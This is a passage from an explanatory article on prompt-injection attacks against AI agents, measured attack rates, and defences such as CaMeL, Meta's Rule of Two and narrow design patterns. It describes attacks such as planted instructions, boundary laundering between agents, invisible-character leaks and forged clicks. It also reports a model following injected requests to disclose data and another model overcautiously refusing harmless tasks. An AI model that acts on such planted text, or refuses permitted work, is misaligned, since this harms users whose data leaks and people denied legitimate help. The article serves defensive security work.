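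Precise requests seem to make some attacks much harder, though users can't anticipate every misreading. Two further types of attack tried to stretch a task beyond an explicit limit, such as an instruction to update only one field, and succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model.

### Why fixed tests give lower rates

A fixed test runs the same planted text against every model, as the six-agent study of financial documents did. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they tend to understate the risk. Developers can train a model on known attacks, and published tests can end up in training data by accident. Fixed tests also leave out attackers who rewrite their text after it fails.

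OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models almost always pass them. Dingeto and Leeney keep their scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

The same problem affects tests of defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, could get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Developers have to settle on a defence before releasing it, and attackers can then look for its weaknesses. The study also included a contest for human attackers, with ten models and five defences. An attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, a stricter requirement than the one for the study's automated attacks.

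In newer work, Dingeto and Leeney compared one fixed attack with repeated attempts and with attempts that adapted to feedback. Repetition raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points, and feedback added another 8.3. But the 95% confidence interval for the effect of feedback ran from −4 to 21 points, so feedback may not have helped. The attacking model, Haiku, also tended to reword an attack when it needed a new approach, and a better attacker might gain more from feedback.

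OpenAI has trained a much stronger automated attacker, GPT-Red. OpenAI tested it against GPT-5.1 in a copy of an indirect injection contest, using scenarios that were not part of GPT-Red's training. It found that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. A low success rate in a human contest can therefore reflect the limits of the contestants as well as the strength of the model.

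OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models to resist attacks. In the company's tests with this attacker, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% per attempt for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, about an eighteenfold reduction. On Gray Swan's outside benchmark, the success rate within 15 attempts fell only about threefold. The two tests count attempts differently, but much of the gap between these reductions would remain if they counted them the same way. Astra has probably learned to resist some patterns in GPT-Red's attacks that other attackers don't share.

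Even a 0.21% success rate gives an attacker about a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, the chance would be about 98%. The newer model is much harder to attack successfully, but an attacker who can make thousands of attempts may still get through.

A test that uses fixed attacks can overstate how well a defence works. For example, Dingeto and Leeney tested AgentRedGuard, a filter they built to screen what tools return, by taking scenarios in which attacks had succeeded and running the same planted text again with the filter on. The attack success rate for three models fell from 85.7–87.9% to about 11%, and the filter raised no false alarms on 110 realistic harmless samples. Existing open filters did far worse on held-out attacks. Among those that rarely raised false alarms, even the best caught almost nothing.

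But the attacker had no chance to rewrite its text to get past AgentRedGuard. The researchers say the filter works partly because the attacks share recognisable surface features, and an attacker who knew this could try to avoid them. When other models wrote the attacks, the filter still caught 85.5% of those from GPT-5.4-mini and 90% of those from Gemini 3 Flash. This is good evidence that the filter doesn't depend on one model's style, but those attacks weren't written to evade it either.

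### Why safeguards can't simply be multiplied

If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, all three together miss only 0.1% of attacks. The filters in Microsoft 365 Copilot were not independent, because they all relied on how the content looked.

Suppose that 5% of attacks use wording that defeats all three safeguards. Each safeguard can still have a 10% failure rate overall, but at least 5% of attacks get through, which is 50 times the 0.1% expected if the safeguards failed independently. If all three miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through and the second and third safeguards add nothing. The individual failure rates are therefore not enough to work out the combined rate.

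Attackers also don't choose attacks at random. Someone who finds text that passes every safeguard can send it to many people, and the average failure rate is then a poor measure of the danger.

Developers can test safeguards together to measure their combined effect. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, added safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, preventing only about a quarter of the successes. The safeguards might do better against an attacker with fewer attempts, but they did not make this agent safe around hostile text.

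### From a followed instruction to actual harm

Most of these tests measure how often a model follows planted instructions. Harm also depends on whether the agent reads those instructions, what its tools allow it to do and whether anything stops the action.

AgentRedBench counts one type of attack as successful if the agent's reply contains the attacker's link. The tool calls are all legitimate, and no harm occurs unless the user clicks the link and the page does damage. In another type, the agent sends a message to the wrong address, which could immediately expose data in a real company. Both types count equally towards the success rates of 32% to 81%.

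OpenAI measured some of the earlier steps separately in a test of how agents respond to messages apparently left by other agents. It gave models a browsing task in a simulated environment with a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. Both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra found the board at least 97.5% of the time. Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. The agents had no internet connection, so Sol could not have sent private information to an outsider even when it followed the instructions.

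Suppose an assistant follows 5% of planted requests to email a file to a stranger. If software outside the model blocks nine in ten of those emails, the stranger receives the file in 0.5% of attempts. Removing the assistant's ability to send anything lowers that to zero. OpenAI took this approach when it used a model without tools to replace the Codex agent that labelled bug reports.

An agent that rarely follows injected instructions can still cause serious harm. In Cline's case, one successful injection was probably enough to expose a publishing token.

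## Designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do

Because one successful injection can be enough, some designers assume that the model will sometimes follow planted text, and they use ordinary software to limit what it can do next.

### CaMeL and the plan fixed in advance

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, one of the most studied of these designs. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes an example from their paper in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in a file of meeting notes, which an attacker may have altered.

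1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. Software called an interpreter runs the program. It opens the notes and stores their contents without showing them to the planning model.
3. A separate reading model, which has no tools, gets the notes and returns a document name and an email address. Planted text can make it return the wrong address but can't add a step to the program.
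4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. Anything derived from the notes carries their tags too.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is ordinary code that looks at the tool, the values and their tags. If the address came from the notes and isn't one the user already trusts, the policy can refuse to send the document or ask the user first.

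Willison proposed the split between a planning model and a reading model in 2023, calling it "dual LLM". His version had no tags or policies, so an attacker who changed Bob's address in the notes would have received the document. He says he likes CaMeL partly because it builds on his idea.

CaMeL would also protect the office worker who asked for a summary of her supplier's email. The program for her request would read the email, summarise it and display the result. It would have no step for sending files, so the supplier's planted request could not make the agent send any.

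### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). That is a small loss in exchange for a guarantee that outside text can't add steps to the plan.

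Later tests found a much larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in the paper's version of AgentDojo but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper presents a rival design, and its tests ran CaMeL's published code through an adapter, which may explain part of the difference from earlier results.

The policies probably explain more of it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) gives results for CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without attacks, using models from 2026.

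| Model | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 |

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on the policies halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. Many useful tasks involve acting on outside information, such as paying the amount on an invoice, and a strict policy can't always tell these from attacks. In a real product, the software could ask the user about a doubtful call instead of refusing it, so some of the lost tasks would become approval prompts.

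Fixing the plan in advance can lower success rates even without policies. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL without policies on industrial maintenance tasks, where an orchestrator shares work among four other agents. Success rates fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures happened because the agent learned something during the task that called for a step the program didn't include.

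Some tasks require an agent to follow helpful instructions that it finds while working. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark that includes such tasks, reports that nearly all defences with near-perfect results on older tests perform poorly on this one. CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks, according to *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026).

Researchers have tried to reduce these losses. The system in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* lets the agent plan in several rounds and performs about as well as an undefended agent on AgentDojo. However, the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure of data, so the result doesn't show how well the system works when a user refuses some. Garby and colleagues built an agent that, with its checks on, completes about as many banking tasks as CaMeL does without policies. It resisted all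 but two of 1,296 attacks. Those two succeeded through plans that marked outside data as trusted. The researchers had included this override because real policies need exceptions.

Other designs keep the ordinary cycle of tool calls and check each call against rules. SecureClaw and a similar system, Progent, each completed 59 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, twice as many as CaMeL, but at least 20 of the 629 attacks got past Progent in that comparison. Progent's own evaluation is more favourable. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%.

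*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a useful test of such rules. The researchers inserted the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had already been hijacked, so the result depended mainly on the software around the model. In interactive use, their controls reduced the task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points.

### What CaMeL does not cover

CaMeL controls which actions an agent takes but not the accuracy of what the agent writes. Planted text in a supplier's email can still make the summary false or affect which of the program's existing branches the interpreter follows. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it offers little protection if the user pastes in text that contains planted instructions.

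Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, a burden CaMeL's developers acknowledge. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about security policies.

Because CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, it can't easily enforce rules about a whole task. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that requires every incident ticket to be resolved or passed to specialists before the agent finishes. Checking each call can block a forbidden action but won't detect that a required one never happened. The paper's extension to CaMeL analyses the whole program before it runs and, if it finds a violation, prompts the planning model to repair the plan. The analysis simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

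The protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The text never changed the orchestrator's plan, but the orchestrator included it in a request to the agent that sent messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers call this "boundary laundering" because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes between agents. ServiceNow's agents had a similar problem, though they had no protection like CaMeL's.

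One design sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. In tests with 949 attacks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with this design. The design only works for agents arranged in a hierarchy, and the researchers tested it without policies.

CaMeL's data tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues found that a value can reveal a secret through a step the program skipped, without being tagged as secret. Retrying repeatedly after a blocked action can also leak information bit by bit. These flaws are in CaMeL's interpreter, and a more careful interpreter could fix them. Garby and colleagues wrote one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that its tracking is sound. The proof still depends on developers labelling their data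 sources correctly.

### Meta's Rule of Two

CaMeL requires a new kind of agent, whereas a developer can apply Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) to an existing one. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
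- it can change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three shouldn't act on its own. A person should approve its actions, or the developer should use another reliable check.

Meta partly based the rule on the lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property is broader because it includes changing things as well as sending data out. It therefore covers attacks like the one on ServiceNow, where the stolen data never left the system, and agents that delete files or edit their own settings.

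Meta gives an example for each permitted pair. A travel assistant can read the web and use the customer's private details if a person confirms every booking and payment. A research assistant can read any website and fill in forms if it runs in a sandbox without the user's logins. A coding agent can change a company's internal systems if it reads only material from trusted authors. An agent may also switch pairs during a session, for example by losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

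The rule is easy to apply but depends on knowing what an agent can reach. Cline's bug-sorting agent might have seemed to have only two of the properties, because its permissions didn't show that the shared cache provided a route to the publishing tokens.

Inputs from trusted sources can also contain untrusted text. Meta suggests that an email assistant could read only messages from trusted people, such as close friends, but a friend can forward a stranger's message or lose control of an account. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access its task requires. It acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent less serious harm, such as misinformation in an agent's answer.

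### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe with current language models. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, they recommend building agents for narrower tasks, so that untrusted text an agent has read can't trigger any harmful action, and they describe six ways to do this.

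| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Make the model choose the wrong action, if the text is in the user's request |
| Plan, then execute | The model decides on its tool calls before reading outside text | Change the content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
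| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the model give the wrong answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Change the values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before reading outside text, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program uses |
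| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message once the model has turned it into a request | Influence that first request |

Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a separate model checks each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly included in the email, but it can't make the agent search for other files. The attacker gains little, since they could have sent a fake invoice anyway.

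Fixing an agent's plan in advance is less effective if the permitted tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an assistant limited to finding and moving files could still move private files to a public folder. They found the stricter patterns hard to apply to broad tasks. Of the six patterns, they matched only the dual LLM pattern to a software engineering agent.

### Summarising a support ticket

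An agent that summarises support tickets can use these ideas together. Suppose a customer writes that a delivery is late, and the ticket also contains planted text requesting the contents of another customer's ticket.

A staff member opens the ticket and clicks a button to request a summary. Software outside the model then gives the agent a credential that can read only this ticket and the company's public help pages. The agent has no access to other tickets, customer accounts or email.

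The model returns a short summary and a category, such as "delivery" or "refund". The software accepts only categories from a fixed list. It saves the summary as plain text in a note that only support staff can see. It doesn't load images or turn web addresses into links, which prevents leaks like EchoLeak.

If the planted text leads the model to request the other ticket, the software refuses because the credential doesn't cover it. It refuses even if the model adds that the customer owns both tickets or that a manager has approved the request. The software also records the refusal so that someone can investigate.

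When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level, according to a suggestion David C quotes from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. In the ServiceNow attack, this would have left the agent with the rights of the user who filed the ticket, even though an administrator had started the task. The Record notes that whoever made the suggestion expected it to "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". An agent summarizing a ticket would lose little, since it needs only the ticket, but an assistant that answers questions from a whole mailbox would lose much more.

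The planted text could still make the summary false. For example, the note might record that staff have confirmed the customer's identity when they haven't, and a colleague might then reset a password for the wrong person. Staff should check facts like this in the company's own records. If another agent later reads the note, the software should treat it as untrusted, or the attack could continue through that agent with more powerful tools.

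If the company later wants the agent to issue refunds too, the refund tool could refund only the order linked to the ticket, only to the original payment method, and only up to a set limit. Larger refunds could require approval from a member of staff.

### When human approval helps

User approval works best when the user expects the action and can easily check it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it suits an email assistant on a desktop computer, where the user has just asked for a message and can read the draft. Approval is harder with a voice assistant. It is a poor safeguard for an assistant that runs system commands, because most people can't tell whether a command is safe.

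Even a careful user can approve an email that leaks private data. Planted text can make an assistant hide the data in the email using characters that don't appear on screen, so the user sees an ordinary message to the right person. Software that tracks where the data came from could warn the user.

People also pay less attention when they have to approve many actions. CaMeL's developers list user fatigue as a limitation, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Willison points out that experts are vulnerable too. The security researcher Troy Hunt, for example, fell for a phishing email in March 2025 while tired from jet lag.

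Approval requests are therefore more useful when they are rare. Software can allow harmless actions and refuse forbidden ones automatically, and ask the user only about the few important actions in between. The request should show the actual recipient, amount or file, taken from the tool call and not from the model's description of it. Gemini's notification flaw showed the risk of letting the model word the request.

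### Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome

The software must also check that a person gave the approval. In the BodySnatcher attack on ServiceNow, the attacker approved the agent's actions. A flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, raised a similar problem in July 2026, although the attack used forged clicks rather than planted text.

The Claude for Chrome extension lets Claude work on websites where the user is signed in. In late April, the security company LayerX reported a flaw called ClaudeBleed that allowed other browser extensions to send Claude instructions. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that Claude for Chrome couldn't reliably tell a user's request from a malicious script's. In May, Anthropic limited such requests to nine built-in tasks. This restricted what another extension could make Claude do,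 but it didn't verify where the requests came from.

Manifold Security, another security company, found that a script could start one of these tasks by imitating a click on Claude's website. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Claude for Chrome didn't check whether the click came from a person, although browsers provide this information. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document and its comments. The flaw was in the extension's code, so the user's choice of Claude model made no difference.

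By default, the user still had to click an approval box before Claude read anything. If the user had turned on a mode called "Act without asking", the forged click started the task and Claude read the data without any further check. Manifold rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 with the approval box and 9.6 without it.

To hijack Claude this way, the other extension needed permission to run scripts on Claude's website. The claim in *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) that any extension a user installs could do this is therefore too broad. But many extensions ask for access to every site, so this requirement is not very demanding.

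Manifold also found that the extension could start with its approval checks off if the address of its panel contained a certain value. A warning appeared only after Claude had begun working. Anthropic replied that only the extension itself could set this value, for tasks the user had already chosen to run unattended. That was true at the time, but another bug could have exposed the setting to an attacker. As with GitHub Copilot, it would be safer to keep the approval setting where nothing else can change it.

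Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report about forged clicks because it was already tracking the underlying problem as part of ClaudeBleed. The Hacker News found both problems still present in the version released on 7 July, and Anthropic had not issued a fix by 14 July. An undated article by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists ClaudeBleed as closed, but this doesn't establish that Anthropic fixed the forged clicks.

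Rejecting clicks made by scripts would block this attack. A product could also ask for a fingerprint or PIN in a window that websites and other extensions can't control. This would slow the user down, so it makes sense only for sensitive actions such as large payments or changes to an account's security.

### Official guidance and better-trained models

David C's advice for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre follows a European standard on AI security, ETSI TS 104 223. He tells organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk that will remain after they take precautions. If a system can't tolerate that risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

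He also recommends logging what a model reads and writes and which tools it calls. Attackers usually need several attempts, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. A defender might see failures like Radware's early ones against ChatGPT. Monitoring is less useful if the attacker can practise on their own copy of the product, as Khan did with Cline's workflow.

David C fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. Developers built databases into many websites before they knew how to protect them, and safer defaults came only after about a decade of break-ins and leaks. Companies are now adding language models to their products similarly, but with no complete fix to adopt later.

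OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies published in August, also centres its advice on limiting agents' actions. It warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take there. Security teams therefore need to verify whom the agent is acting for and keep its tasks within permitted bounds. Mellafe Zuvic found that toolkits for building agents lack this check by default.

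Some vendors have already added limits of this kind. ServiceNow removes roles that an agent doesn't need, and GitHub blocks writes to the main branch's cache from jobs that outsiders can trigger. These measures are much narrower than CaMeL, but they interfere less with ordinary work.

The case for better-trained models is that they reduce the risk without restricting what an agent can do. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, with no added defence, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.5, CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks and prevented no additional attacks. If models keep improving, many companies may reasonably decide that such a restrictive design isn't worth using.

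However, these attacks were fixed in advance, and the researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result doesn't show that it could resist an attacker who kept adapting. Training can also have side effects. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in the same benchmark, perhaps because it had learned to associate the setting with attacks. David C doubts that training can ever be a complete fix.

Training and restrictive designs help with different risks. A company that can't tolerate even one unauthorised payment needs software that blocks such payments. But software can't easily judge whether a summary is accurate. In the support ticket example, a credential can keep the agent out of other customers' tickets, but preventing a false summary depends on the model or on a colleague who checks it.
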